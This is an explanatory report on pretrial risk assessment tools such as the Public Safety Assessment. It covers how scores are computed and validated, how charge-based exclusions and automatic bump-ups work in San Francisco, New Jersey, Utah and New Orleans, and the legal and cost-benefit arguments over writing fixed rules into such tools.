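# Exclusion Rules and Automatic Overrides in Pretrial Risk Assessment

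## Pretrial release and the risk scores judges are given

Pretrial release means letting an arrested person go home while the criminal case against them is pending. In the United States, a judge usually rules on it within a day or two of the arrest, when the charge is still unproven. In many courts the judge also sees a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again if released. Some places add fixed rules that override the score when the charge appears on a list. The dispute is over whether the tool should include these rules or whether judges should get only the score and weigh the charge themselves.

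Suppose San Francisco police book a 30-year-old man into jail for robbery. He has one earlier conviction, a misdemeanour for which he received a short jail sentence. He has never missed a court date and has no other open case. On the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial tool, he scores 2 out of 6 for missing court and 3 out of 6 for a new arrest, with no warning for violence. During the city's 2016–17 pilot of the PSA, the local grid matched those scores to the lightest option available, release with court reminders. But *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) describes a list of charges, including robbery, that automatically produced the strictest recommendation, "Release Not Recommended". Either policymakers must decide in advance how much a robbery charge should count for everyone, or the judge must decide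 in each case.

### From arrest to first appearance

A San Francisco officer who makes an arrest can cite and release the person (for some low-level misdemeanours) or take them to the county jail. At the jail, the officer tells a sheriff's deputy which charges to book the person on, and these charges are the legal basis for holding them. Prosecutors then review the case and decide what to file, which takes about 48 hours. Staff produce the risk report within 24 hours, so any charges that affect it are the police's booking charges, which prosecutors may later drop or reduce. Waiting for the prosecutors' decision would keep everyone in jail for days, including the low-risk people the tool is meant to get out quickly.

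The first appearance, or arraignment, comes next. It usually takes place 24 to 36 hours after booking, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a test of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon. The court tells the person the charges, and the person can enter a plea. Some courts decide on release in the same hearing, and others do so over several.

The judge's lightest option is release on recognizance, which means release on a promise to return. The judge can also attach conditions, such as regular phone calls to a supervising agency, drug tests or a GPS monitor. According to a fact sheet from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that supports courts using the PSA, these must be the least restrictive conditions that will get the person back to court and keep them out of trouble. The judge can also set money bail or, where the law allows, order detention.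 Money bail can also result in detention if the defendant cannot pay. *Evidence Over Imitation*, by Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues, cites federal figures for the 75 most populous counties in 2009, when nearly 90 percent of the felony defendants in jail awaiting trial were there because they could not meet the financial terms of their release.

### The legal starting point

The law presumes an accused person innocent and treats release as the default. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the standard statement of this principle in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), writing that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial is "the carefully limited exception". In the same decision, the Court upheld the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which lets federal judges hold people before trial because they are dangerous. The Act had been challenged by Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the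 Genovese crime family.

The majority accepted the Act largely because of how it limits that power. Prosecutors can seek detention in certain categories of serious case, including crimes of violence and major drug offences, but the charge alone isn't enough to justify it. They must persuade a judge, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The accused can have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. The judge weighs the charge, the strength of the evidence, the person's background and the danger they pose, and must give written reasons.

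*Salerno* is a narrower ruling than its reputation suggests. The challengers attacked the Act as a whole, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully, and they failed. The Court relied on a finding by Congress that people arrested for the listed crimes are far more likely to do something dangerous after arrest, a prediction that data could in principle confirm or refute. But it did not approve detention by category of charge. Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected to the idea that "a person innocent of any crime may be jailed indefinitely" over allegations that the law presumes to be untrue.

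States often set tighter limits. The California Supreme Court held in *In re Kowalczyk* (2026) that outside capital cases a judge may refuse bail only for felonies involving violence or sexual assault, or felonies where the accused has threatened someone with great bodily harm. The evidence of guilt must also be strong, and the judge must find a substantial likelihood of serious injury or of the accused carrying out the threat. When a judge requires bail in other cases, the amount must generally be one that the accused can reasonably attain. (Gerald Kowalczyk had tried to buy a hamburger with credit cards that other people had lost. A trial judge set bail at $75,000 and later refused it altogether, noting his 64 past convictions.) A robbery charge could count as a violent felony for the man in the example, but the judge would still have to find a substantial likelihood of serious injury.

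It is unclear how much this will change in practice. The Marshall Project (2026) reported that lawyers were waiting to see how courts would apply the ruling. It also noted that the same court's 2021 decision against jailing people for being poor had seemed like a landmark too. A 2024 report from the UCLA School of Law found no evidence that the 2021 decision had reduced California's pretrial jail population or its bail amounts.

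### How the PSA turns a record into a score

An empirical score takes its factors and weights from data on what past defendants did after release. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, developed the PSA this way, and its stated purpose bears directly on the robbery case. In its description of the tool, *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the foundation wrote approvingly of communities "shifting away from decision making based primarily on a defendant's charge" and towards the individual's level of risk.

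Researchers searched records from roughly 300 jurisdictions for the factors that best predicted a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. (The 2016 document gives the number of cases as 1.5 million, while current guidance gives about 750,000.) They kept nine factors and gave each a whole number of points based on how strongly it correlated with the outcome. The points below are from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Two factors have a variant with its own points, so the table has eleven rows before the totals.

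| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
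| Past violent convictions | – | 1 (one or two) or 2 (three or more) | 1 (one or two) or 2 (three or more) |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 (once) or 4 (more) | 1 (once) or 2 (more) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Software adds up each column separately. It converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6, grouping totals that had nearly the same outcomes in the original data. For missed court, totals of 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7 points become scores of 1 to 6, respectively. For new arrests, the bands are 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–13 points. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is yes at 4 or more points.

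The man booked for robbery gets 1 point on the missed court scale for his past conviction, which converts to a score of 2. On the new arrest scale, he gets 1 point for the misdemeanour and 2 for the jail sentence, which convert to a score of 3. On the violence scale, he gets 2 points for the robbery and 1 for the conviction, which leaves him one point short of the flag.

Only the violence column in the table uses the current charge. If the officer had booked him for theft instead, his two scores would have been the same, and his violence points would have fallen from 3 to 1, with the flag still off. The charge can decide the flag in other cases. If his old misdemeanour had been violent, the robbery charge would have brought him to 4 points, enough for a flag. Someone whose current charge is not violent can reach 4 only with another case pending and at least three violent convictions.

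Whether a charge counts as violent depends on its legal label. Staff check whether any current charge is on a local list, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022). California's list, the Chief Probation Officers of California's *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025), includes robbery and attempted robbery.

### How well the scores predict

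The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the bad outcome was scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. Suppose a court releases five people. Two, with scores of 5 and 2, miss court. The other three, with scores of 1, 2 and 4, appear. Pairing each person who missed court with each person who appeared makes six pairs. The person with a 5 scored higher than all three who appeared, which counts as 3. The person who missed court with a 2 scored higher than one, tied with one and scored lower than one, which counts as 1.5. The total is 4.5 out of 6, an AUC of 0.75.

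In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) tested risk scores on 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. The AUC was 0.713 for missed court, 0.678 for new crime and 0.584 for the violence flag. Among people with the lowest missed-court score, 90 percent made their court dates, compared with 48.5 percent of those with the highest. The share with no new arrests or charges fell from 92 percent at the lowest new-crime score to about 60 percent at the highest. These differences are real, but even at the highest scores, about half of people made their court dates and most had no new arrests or charges.

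By these figures, the robbery defendant's "low" scores make him look like an ordinary released felony defendant. About 83 percent of New Mexico defendants with his missed-court score appeared in court, somewhat more than the 76 percent overall. Of those with his new-arrest score, 79.7 percent had no new arrest, almost exactly the sample average.

The violence flag is a much weaker predictor. Flagged people had a violent rearrest rate of 12.7 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for everyone else, so the flag does identify a riskier group. But the study's counts imply that only about 28 percent of the people later arrested for violence had been flagged, and that about seven in eight flagged people had no such arrest. Severson and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of violence and the crudeness of a yes-or-no signal. The result is awkward because violence is what people worry about most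 when the charge is robbery, and the flag is the only part of the PSA that takes the charge into account.

Accuracy also varies by place. In Multnomah County, Lovins and Magnuson examined 7,077 cases and found accuracy of 0.633 for missed court, 0.658 for new arrests and 0.524 for the flag, which is barely above chance. The county had already chosen not to show judges the flag. For felonies alone, the first two figures dropped to 0.587 and 0.592, well below those from New Mexico, where the sample was all felonies. Lovins and Magnuson suspect that long felony cases give all defendants more time to miss court or be arrested again, whatever their score, but they could not tell from their data whether this explained the drop.

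Every tool of this kind is also limited because, as Bechtel and colleagues point out, its developers can learn only from people whom judges released. If judges seldom released people charged with robbery, or released only those who seemed safest, the data would be a poor guide to how the people they detained would have behaved.

### Score, recommendation and decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives an estimate of risk, such as scores of 2 and 3 with no flag. It does not define how much risk is too much. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* states explicitly that the assessment itself does not recommend release, conditions or detention. People often write that "the PSA recommended" something, which confuses the estimate with a policy and a ruling.

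A local policy turns the scores into a recommendation. According to California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco*, the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney were among those who wrote that city's policy, including its overrides for certain charges. Multnomah County uses the same tool, but its grid contains no recommendation against release, and its strictest level of supervision is a weekly phone call and perhaps one visit a month. Official guidance, in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), now also advises that the local grid should never include detention. It forbids courts to alter the nine factors or their points but lets them choose the release conditions.

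Research can also blur the boundary between the PSA and the rules used with it. Lum and colleagues, describing the older San Francisco system, treat the list of charges and the grid as steps within the PSA. A critic who writes that the PSA included a recommendation against someone's release may be describing the same document as a defender who replies that the PSA includes no recommendations.

The judge decides whether to release a defendant, and usually knows things that no score includes, such as the facts of the alleged crime, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's housing and work, and what the victim and the lawyers say. Judges in Multnomah County use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor someone they have already agreed to release. In San Francisco's pilot, the form for the man booked for robbery would have shown his two modest scores, a mark that his charge had triggered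 an exclusion, and the words "Release Not Recommended". The judge could still have released him.

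## How exclusions and automatic increases work inside a risk tool

During the 2016–17 pilot, San Francisco staff followed four steps to make a recommendation after an arrest. The case of the man booked for robbery stopped at the second step.

### San Francisco's four steps

In step 1 of the procedure that Lum and colleagues describe, staff calculate the PSA's two scores and the violence flag.

Step 2 contains the exclusions. Staff give the strictest recommendation, "Release Not Recommended", if any of these is true:

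- The person arrived by extradition to face the current charge.
- The booking charge is on a fixed list: robbery, carjacking, murder, voluntary manslaughter, torture, aggravated mayhem, escape, breaking a protective order issued over domestic violence, or a felony charge of stalking, sexual assault or domestic violence.
- The current charge is violent and the person has the violence flag.

For the listed charges, an attempt, conspiracy or solicitation counts the same as the completed crime. Missing court on a listed charge also counts the same. Once a defendant is excluded, staff don't need to continue the assessment.

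In step 3, everyone else goes to the matrix, a grid that gives a recommendation for each combination of missed-court score and new-arrest score. The lightest is release with court reminders, and the next adds two phone check-ins a week. Above that is "assertive case management", which means four check-ins a week, at least two of them in person, and an assessment of the person's needs. The strictest is "Release Not Recommended", which people with high enough scores get whatever their charge.

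In Step 4, staff apply the bump-ups, raising the recommendation by one level for misdemeanour domestic violence, misdemeanour stalking, arson, sex crimes against a person, violations of other protective orders, felonies that inflict great bodily injury, and crimes involving the use of a weapon, caustic chemical, flammable substance or explosive. They also raise it by one level if the person has the violence flag but the current charge isn't violent.

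The man's scores of 2 and 3 put him in a cell with the lightest recommendation. His booking charge then decides whether he stays there or moves up:

| Booking charge | Rule that applies | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | None | Release with court reminders |
| Misdemeanour domestic violence | Bump-up | Release with reminders and two phone check-ins a week |
| Robbery | Exclusion for a listed charge | Release Not Recommended |
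| Misdemeanour domestic violence, if his old conviction was for a violent offence | Exclusion for a violent charge plus the flag | Release Not Recommended |

In the last row, one extra violence point would trigger the flag and take him from two phone calls a week to advice against release. California's list of violent offences includes misdemeanour injury to a spouse or partner, so a booking for that offence leaves him one point short of the flag, just as the robbery did. A violent old conviction would supply the missing point. It would also raise his new-arrest total from 3 points to 4, but both totals convert to a score of 3, so he would stay in the same cell of the matrix.

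A bump-up starts from the person's place in the matrix, so someone with low scores usually still gets a lighter recommendation than someone with high scores and the same charge. An exclusion gives both of them the same recommendation, "Release Not Recommended". This moves a person with the lowest scores up three levels but changes nothing for a person whose scores had already led to that recommendation, so exclusions have the largest effect on the people whom the score rates as safest. The two rules have the same result for a person whose scores lead to assertive case management, because a bump-up from that level also ends in "Release Not Recommended".

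In the pilot cases that had finished when Lum and colleagues did their analysis, exclusions applied to 29.4 percent and bump-ups to 23.7 percent, often because of charges that never led to a conviction. Those figures include people whose recommendation would have been the strictest anyway. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, Skog and Lacoe's study for the California Policy Lab, counted only the cases where an override changed the recommendation. This happened in about 28 percent of the 13,411 cases they studied from May 2016 to the end of 2019. The rate was 26 percent when the person got out before the case ended and 33 percent when the person stayed in jail throughout. This gap doesn't show that the overrides kept people in jail, because the detained group also had higher scores.

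Staff mostly applied the rules consistently. Lum and colleagues wrote code to reproduce the procedure, and its final recommendation matched the one on the form in 97.4 percent of cases. Most of the mismatches came from one cell of the matrix, for people who scored 5 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest. The recommendation in that cell was "Release Not Recommended" for any felony or violent misdemeanour, and case management for other charges. Some staff seem to have read the first category as covering only violent felonies. Staff also disagreed about whether brandishing an imitation gun or carrying a loaded gun counted as using a weapon, so only some gave a bump-up in those cases.

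The exclusion list grew after the pilot. Skog and Lacoe count 12 groups of offences at the start and another seven added by July 2019, six of which were firearm charges. San Francisco was still using the four steps in 2021, although the PSA's developer had stopped recommending them by then.

### How the rules differ in effect

Under some policies, the person never gets a score. The Crime and Justice Institute (CJI) describes places that don't assess people facing certain charges, such as violent crimes, drunk driving, contempt of court, probation violations and sex offences. Several of these are not especially grave, so seriousness can't be the only reason for the policy. A San Francisco judge who disagreed with the robbery exclusion could look at the man's scores on the same form, but a judge whose court doesn't assess robbery defendants has no score to compare with the charge. Researchers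 who later want to test the policy have to reconstruct the missing scores from old records.

New Jersey scores people first and then advises against releasing many of them because of the charge. One of the twelve steps in New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) lists charges that lead to "No Release Recommended" regardless of the scores. These include manslaughter, sexual assault, carjacking, escape and first-degree robbery. San Francisco's list covered robbery of any degree, so a lesser robbery would trigger an exclusion there but not in New Jersey, where staff would go on to the matrix.

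Some of New Jersey's exclusions do not depend on the charge. A score of 6 on either scale normally leads to a recommendation against release, and so do two earlier arrests on separate occasions if both sets of charges were still pending at the time of the new offence. The PSA score reflects only whether the person had a charge pending, so a second open case can trigger this exclusion without raising the score.

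New Jersey's forms also print a short reason next to the recommendation, and for some years the reason could be misleading. When police charged someone with attempted murder, the form printed "Charge(s) include murder", and readers had to check another column to learn that the charge was an attempt. Three appellate decisions raised the problem. In response, *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2021), a directive from the head of the state's court administration, ordered new wording that identifies attempts, conspiracies and solicitations. It did not change scores or recommendations. A person charged with attempted robbery still got "No Release Recommended", but the judge could now see from the label that the charge was an attempt. The relabelled exclusions, for murder, manslaughter, sexual assault, robbery, carjacking and escape, all have counterparts in the 2024 framework.

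That framework also shows how quickly officials can add a rule. On October 18, 2024, New Jersey created two crimes, home invasion burglary and residential burglary. On November 19, the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) made arrest warrants the presumed response to both, and a revised framework followed three days later. Home invasion burglary now leads to advice against release by itself, and residential burglary does so when the person also faces a firearm charge. The offences were only five weeks old, so nobody could have had outcome data for them. Officials may have drawn on experience with ordinary burglary cases, but adding a charge to a list doesn't require records of what released defendants went on to do, as building an empirical score does.

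For less serious charges, New Jersey raises the level of supervision instead. Staff raise it one level if the charge falls under the No Early Release Act, a law that delays parole for people convicted of listed violent crimes, and no earlier step has dealt with it. They then raise it one level if the person faces one of several weapons charges, such as carrying a handgun without a permit. With both increases, someone whose scores point to release without monitoring can end up with a monthly phone call and a monthly visit. At the top of the scale, an increase turns release with electronic monitoring or home detention into "No Release Recommended".

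Utah has both small and large increases. Under Utah Courts' *A Guide to Manually Calculating a Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018), staff check the charge against two lists. In its examples, a "Step Up" offence moves a person from release level 1 to level 2, while a "Hold or Max" offence moves a person from release without conditions straight to level 5, the highest. The larger increase is effectively an exclusion, because the score no longer affects the result.

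But in Davis County, Utah, the top level of Utah Courts' *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* is still a form of release. People charged with violent, step-up or maximum offences are supervised more closely, which affects, for example, how often they report and how often staff check for new arrests. Electronic monitoring and drug tests need a court order at every level. A Utah exclusion can therefore be much less restrictive for a defendant than a San Francisco one, even though both apply regardless of the score.

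Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* says the state adopted the PSA because judges had been relying on a schedule of bail amounts for each crime, so "the current criminal charge has become a proxy for public safety risk". Utah's two offence lists bring back some of that reliance on the charge, though only for selected offences and without setting bail amounts. The Utah courts' website still offered the guide, the offence lists and the county frameworks in June 2026.

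The New Orleans matrix has no list of charges. According to the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the violence flag raises a person's risk level by one, and nothing else does. The man booked for robbery, with scores of 2 and 3 and no flag, would be at level 2 of 5. At that level, the city recommends release with a monthly phone call and monthly checks for new arrests. If his old conviction had been for a violent offence, the flag would move him to level 3, which adds a monthly meeting. In both situations, San Francisco's rules advised against releasing him.

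In New Orleans, a violent charge still adds points towards the flag, but so does the person's record, and the weights come from data. Only the size of the increase is a local choice. People at level 5 get a detention hearing rather than a recommendation against release. The matrix was still on the city's website in April 2026, but that doesn't show that judges were using it.

The flag matters more when a framework combines it with the charge. In New Jersey and San Francisco, a flagged defendant whose current charge is violent is normally not recommended for release. This counts the charge twice, once in the points that produce the flag and again as a condition of the exclusion.

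A rule can also be optional. Lum and colleagues note that the first guidance to replace the four-step framework removed exclusions and bump-ups from the formal procedure and offered them as examples of "additional guidance". One sample instruction for staff was to "consider increasing" the release level of anyone with the flag. Advancing Pretrial's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* now bases the release level on the person's assessed likelihood of success, and the official advice is to drop automatic increases.

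### Tool rules, statutes and individual decisions

None of these rules can keep anyone in jail without a judge's decision. The law determines whom a judge may detain, and it can be narrower than a tool's list. The Utah courts' FAQ, which cites an older version of the statute, lists only a few situations in which a judge could refuse bail outright. These included a capital charge, and a felony charge supported by substantial evidence if there was also clear and convincing evidence that the person was a substantial danger or likely to flee the court's jurisdiction. Putting an offence on the "Hold or Max" list did not extend that power.

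New Jersey builds this kind of legal limit into the tool as a fixed rule that overrides the score in the defendant's favour. In the framework's last step, staff check whether the law allows detention for the most serious charge. If it doesn't, they replace any recommendation against release with release under monitoring, which involves a call and a visit every other week, and mark the person "Not Legally Eligible for Detention". A defendant with the worst possible scores and a minor charge therefore gets a recommendation of release.

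Elsewhere in the same framework, the legal weight of "No Release Recommended" depends on the charge. For carjacking the recommendation is only advisory, but for murder it accompanies a statutory presumption of detention that would apply even if the PSA didn't exist.

Certain gun crimes fall in between. A law signed in June 2022 orders staff to recommend against release when a defendant is charged with one of them (Grant, *Criminal Justice Reform*, 2022). If a judge first finds probable cause that the defendant committed the crime, the law lets the judge treat that recommendation as prima facie evidence, which is enough to overcome the presumption of release unless rebutted. The law doesn't create a presumption of detention, and prosecutors must still prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be adequate. A "No Release Recommended" result for any other reason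 doesn't count as prima facie evidence. The law exempts some gun charges, including carrying a handgun without a permit, which by themselves bring only the one-level increase.

In 2026, New Jersey legislators asked how many people had faced charges under the gun law and were "thus denied pretrial release", wording that treats a recommendation as an order. The New Jersey Judiciary replied that the law dictates what staff recommend, but judges make the decision and can detain someone only if prosecutors ask for it. Its figures for the year to June 2025 support this. People whom judges detained accounted for 74 of the 146 detention-eligible charges under the listed gun statutes, or about half. One person may account for several charges, and the judiciary could not say how often prosecutors had asked for detention. It also described the PSA and the required recommendation as current practice.

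A2J Lab's *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report* (2024) describes the framework in Dane County, Wisconsin, as a combination of PSA scores, local policies and values, state law and available resources. A judge who sees only the final recommendation can't tell which of these produced it. New Jersey's printed reasons help judges tell, so their wording was worth correcting.

Discretionary overrides differ from these rules because an official chooses them after looking at one person's case. The Utah guide allows staff to recommend something other than the standard conditions in extenuating circumstances, and the judge can depart from their recommendation. In San Francisco, Skog and Lacoe found that judges released 27 percent of people by the first arraignment despite a recommendation against it, and declined to release 30 percent of those the framework recommended for release.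 The robbery exclusion, by contrast, applied to every robbery booking before a judge considered the facts.

### How much weight the charge gets

In slides on their San Francisco study, Lum and colleagues label one part of the process "based on statistical models" and the part with the exclusions and bump-ups "based on politics". The distinction is useful, but the matrix also involves policy. Data can show that people with certain scores have, say, a 45 to 50 percent chance of a new arrest. As Skog and Lacoe point out, one place might advise against releasing them and another might release them under intensive supervision, and the choice between them can't be made on statistics alone. The matrix's designers can also build the charge directly into it, without a separate list of exclusions.

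Matrices in Indiana appear to give more weight to the current charge than to the risk assessment. Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023), in *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, found this by coding the structure of matrices from 29 counties that all used the same risk tool and had obtained or were seeking state certification for their pretrial work. From this they estimated that the assessments probably explain 20 to 36 percent of the variation in judges' decisions.

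A hypothetical matrix shows how a score can account for such a small share of the variance. Suppose the score adds 0, 1 or 2 levels of supervision, the charge adds 0, 2 or 4, and defendants are spread evenly across the nine combinations. The charge has twice the weight of the score, but variance grows with the square of the weight, so the charge accounts for 80 percent of the variance in recommendations and the score for 20 percent. With equal weights, each would account for half. The score's share of the variance in actual decisions would normally be lower, since judges don't always follow the matrix.

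The Indiana estimate is a projection that Lowder and colleagues derived from the counties' written policies and typical rates of adherence (how often judges' decisions match the recommendation). The figure would change if judges followed the matrix more or less often than usual. Adherence doesn't affect their finding that, in those counties, a defendant's charge did more than the risk assessment to determine what the written policy recommended.

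## The case for writing fixed rules into the tool

*Pretrial*, a guide from the US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance, also advises courts to combine the score with the charge, as Indiana's counties did. It recommends a grid based on the defendant's likelihood of missing court or reoffending and the severity of the charge. In its example, from Mesa County, Colorado, the recommendations range from release with few conditions for low-risk defendants facing minor charges to intensive supervision or detention for high-risk defendants facing grave ones. The presumption of detention applies only to violent felonies.

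The guide leaves open how much the charge should count and whether it should ever determine the recommendation by itself. Supporters of exclusions and bump-ups offer several arguments that it sometimes should, though some of these arguments justify only measures much weaker than an exclusion.

### Likelihood and gravity

In the data behind the PSA's new-arrest score, an arrest for shoplifting counts as much as an arrest for murder. Gouldin (2020), in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making*, criticises most tools for predicting crime of any kind without weighting the probability by the seriousness of the predicted offence, as a rigorous cost-benefit calculation might. Communities may well want detention at a lower probability for violent crime than for other crime. Gouldin, a law professor, wants better scores rather than exclusions, but the same point is probably the best argument for including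 severity in the tool.

The calculation is one of expected harm:

expected harm = probability of the crime × harm the crime would do

Suppose a woman accused of shoplifting has a 40 percent chance of stealing again if released, and a theft does 1 unit of harm. Her expected harm is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A man accused of attempted murder has only a 2 percent chance of committing a serious violent crime, which would do 100 units of harm. His expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2, five times hers. His expected harm is higher than hers as long as the violent crime is more than 20 times as harmful as the theft. A court that looked only at the chance of a new arrest would rank her as the greater risk.

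This shows that severity matters, but not that the man should be in jail, because detention also does harm. Detained people can lose their jobs and homes, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance cites research that detention can make later offending more likely. Suppose detention does 5 units of harm. It is worthwhile only if the expected harm of release is above 5, so the probability of the crime must be above 5 divided by the crime's harm. That threshold is 5 percent for the violent crime and 500 percent for the theft, so no probability of theft is high enough to justify detention. The man's probability is 2 percent, so he should be released, while someone with the same charge and a 10 percent probability should be detained.

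A grave charge can therefore lower the threshold a great deal, but whether a person is above it still depends on the probability. On this reasoning, an exclusion makes sense only if almost everyone facing the charge is above the threshold. If a killing counts as 1,000 units rather than 100, the threshold drops to 0.5 percent, and a blanket rule for murder starts to look reasonable. The same rule is harder to defend for robbery or escape, which were on San Francisco's list alongside murder. A bump-up fits the calculation better because it accounts for the gravity of the charge and still uses the score.

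The argument also assumes that people charged with serious crimes tend to commit serious crimes if released, which needs to be tested with data. The formula counts the harm of the crime a person might commit next, while an exclusion is based on the crime police say the person has already committed.

The PSA partly meets the objection because its violence flag separates violent arrests from the rest. Gouldin counted only two tools out of about eight that specifically predicted violence, the PSA and a commercial product called COMPAS. But the PSA's flag is a weak predictor, so a supporter of fixed rules can reasonably say that the PSA doesn't fully meet the objection.

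The missed-court score has a similar problem. Gouldin divides people who miss court into those who flee the area, those who stay but persistently avoid court, and those whose absences cost less to deal with and are easier to prevent. No tool in use distinguished between them. If someone accused of murder flees, there may never be a trial, but the score counts this the same as a forgotten hearing in a shoplifting case.

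The tools' failure to account for gravity worries victims' advocates most directly in domestic violence cases, because the likely victim is often a known person. Janda, Bechtel and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the Relationship of Domestic Violence Charges on Release and Detention Decision-Making* that general pretrial tools were not designed to predict domestic violence. They typically leave out earlier incidents with a partner, assaults that are getting worse, and threats to kill. San Francisco's exclusion and bump-up for domestic violence filled this gap crudely. A court could instead use a specialised assessment, such as the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, which police usually complete before passing the result to the court. This would account for the danger to the victim without treating every defendant with the same charge as equally dangerous.

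### The people judges rarely release

Another argument is that the data cover only people whom judges released, so they contain little about people facing the most serious charges. In the two counties that Janda and colleagues studied, courts released people in 14,370 of 20,188 bookings. No one knows what the rest would have done if released, and they were not a random sample, since about 39 percent of the detained group already had a charge pending, compared with 27 percent of those released.

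The problem gets much worse when release is rare. Suppose police arrest 100 people for murder, judges release the 10 who seem safest, and police arrest one of those 10 again. The rearrest rate among the released is 10 percent. If judges had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 1 percent, if police arrested none of the other 90 again, to 91 percent, if they arrested all of them. If judges instead release 90 of 100 people accused of theft, and police arrest 18 of them again, the possible range is only 18 to 28 percent.

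| | Theft | Murder |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 90 | 10 |
| Released and arrested again | 18 | 1 |
| Rate among those released | 20% | 10% |
| Possible rate if judges had released everyone | 18–28% | 1–91% |

The PSA still scores a person accused of murder, treating that person much like others with a similar record. It counts a murder charge the same as any other violent charge, and most people whom judges release on violent charges are presumably accused of something less serious. A supporter of exclusions can argue that a score based on so little evidence about people accused of murder should not lead to a recommendation of release.

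This argument applies to some charges more than others. Courts released people in nearly 68 percent of the domestic violence bookings that Janda and colleagues examined, close to the 72 percent for other bookings. Release may be rarer for felonies alone, but those rates should leave plenty of records to learn from. So missing data can justify an exclusion for murder without justifying one for every charge on San Francisco's list.

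Even for murder, the range in the example starts at 1 percent. Uncertainty about how dangerous these defendants are is a good reason to warn the judge that the score is unreliable, but a weaker reason to advise against releasing any of them. If judges follow that advice, the data needed to estimate the danger will remain unavailable.

### Who decides how much risk is too much

Better data would not settle what level of risk justifies detention. Gouldin quotes other legal scholars who say that this question has "no easy answer". She notes that legislators used to answer it by creating rebuttable presumptions of detention for certain offences, as Congress did in federal law. If the answer depends on how a community values liberty and safety, there is a good case for leaving it to officials the community can vote out. On this view, judges are making policy when they each decide alone how much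 a robbery charge should count.

The argument for fixed rules can also appeal to people who don't want more detention, as New York shows. Its legislators refused to let judges consider how dangerous a defendant might be. As a compromise, they kept money bail available for most violent felonies, sex-related charges and some domestic violence offences. They also required police to ticket and release people accused of most misdemeanours and some nonviolent felonies. The list of charges therefore protected many defendants from individual predictions of danger.

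But an elected body can put an offence on a list for a bad reason. When Congress passed the Bail Reform Act, a Senate committee report counted the risk of further drug trafficking as a danger to the community. Gouldin writes that if the committee assumed violence normally accompanies trafficking, later research refutes that assumption.

The democratic argument is also weaker for many tools than for statutes, because legislators directly ordered only some of the tools' rules, such as New Jersey's 2022 gun provision. Courts and other agencies helped write San Francisco's exclusions, and New Jersey's judiciary maintains that state's framework. A court that relies on this argument should be able to cite a vote that approved the rule.

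### New laws in North Carolina and Texas

Legislators and voters have recently held several such votes. In August 2025 an attacker fatally stabbed 23-year-old Iryna Zarutska on a light-rail train in Charlotte, North Carolina. Within weeks, the state's General Assembly passed Iryna's Law, 81 to 31 in the House and 28 to 8 in the Senate. Governor Josh Stein signed it on October 3, and most of its release rules took effect on December 1, as Carolina Journal reported.

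The law creates a presumption against releasing anyone charged with a "violent offense". According to *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release* (Bromell, 2025), the category includes the more serious felonies that involve assault, force or the threat of force, attempts to commit them, and certain drug offences involving fentanyl. The defendant can rebut the presumption. If the judge or magistrate then allows release, they must require either a secured bond, which is backed by money or property, or both a secured bond and house arrest. Some defendants with a previous violent charge must have house arrest if it is available. The official must also explain the conditions in writing, citing the defendant's criminal history and other circumstances.

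The man booked for robbery in San Francisco would very probably face this presumption in North Carolina, because robbery involves force or the threat of it. His low scores could help him rebut it, but a judge still could not release him on a promise to return, because the law abolished that option for everyone. Courts therefore have a practical reason to write some rules into a tool, since a grid that didn't reflect the law could recommend something the judge has no power to order.

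Senator Danny Britt told a committee that the bill was largely a response to the Charlotte attack and described a presumption "based on the danger analysis", according to Carolina Journal. But under the law, the charge alone triggers the presumption. House majority leader Brenden Jones said in a statement, also published by Carolina Journal, that the law "restores accountability in our courts". Supporters wanted the law partly to limit what judges could do.

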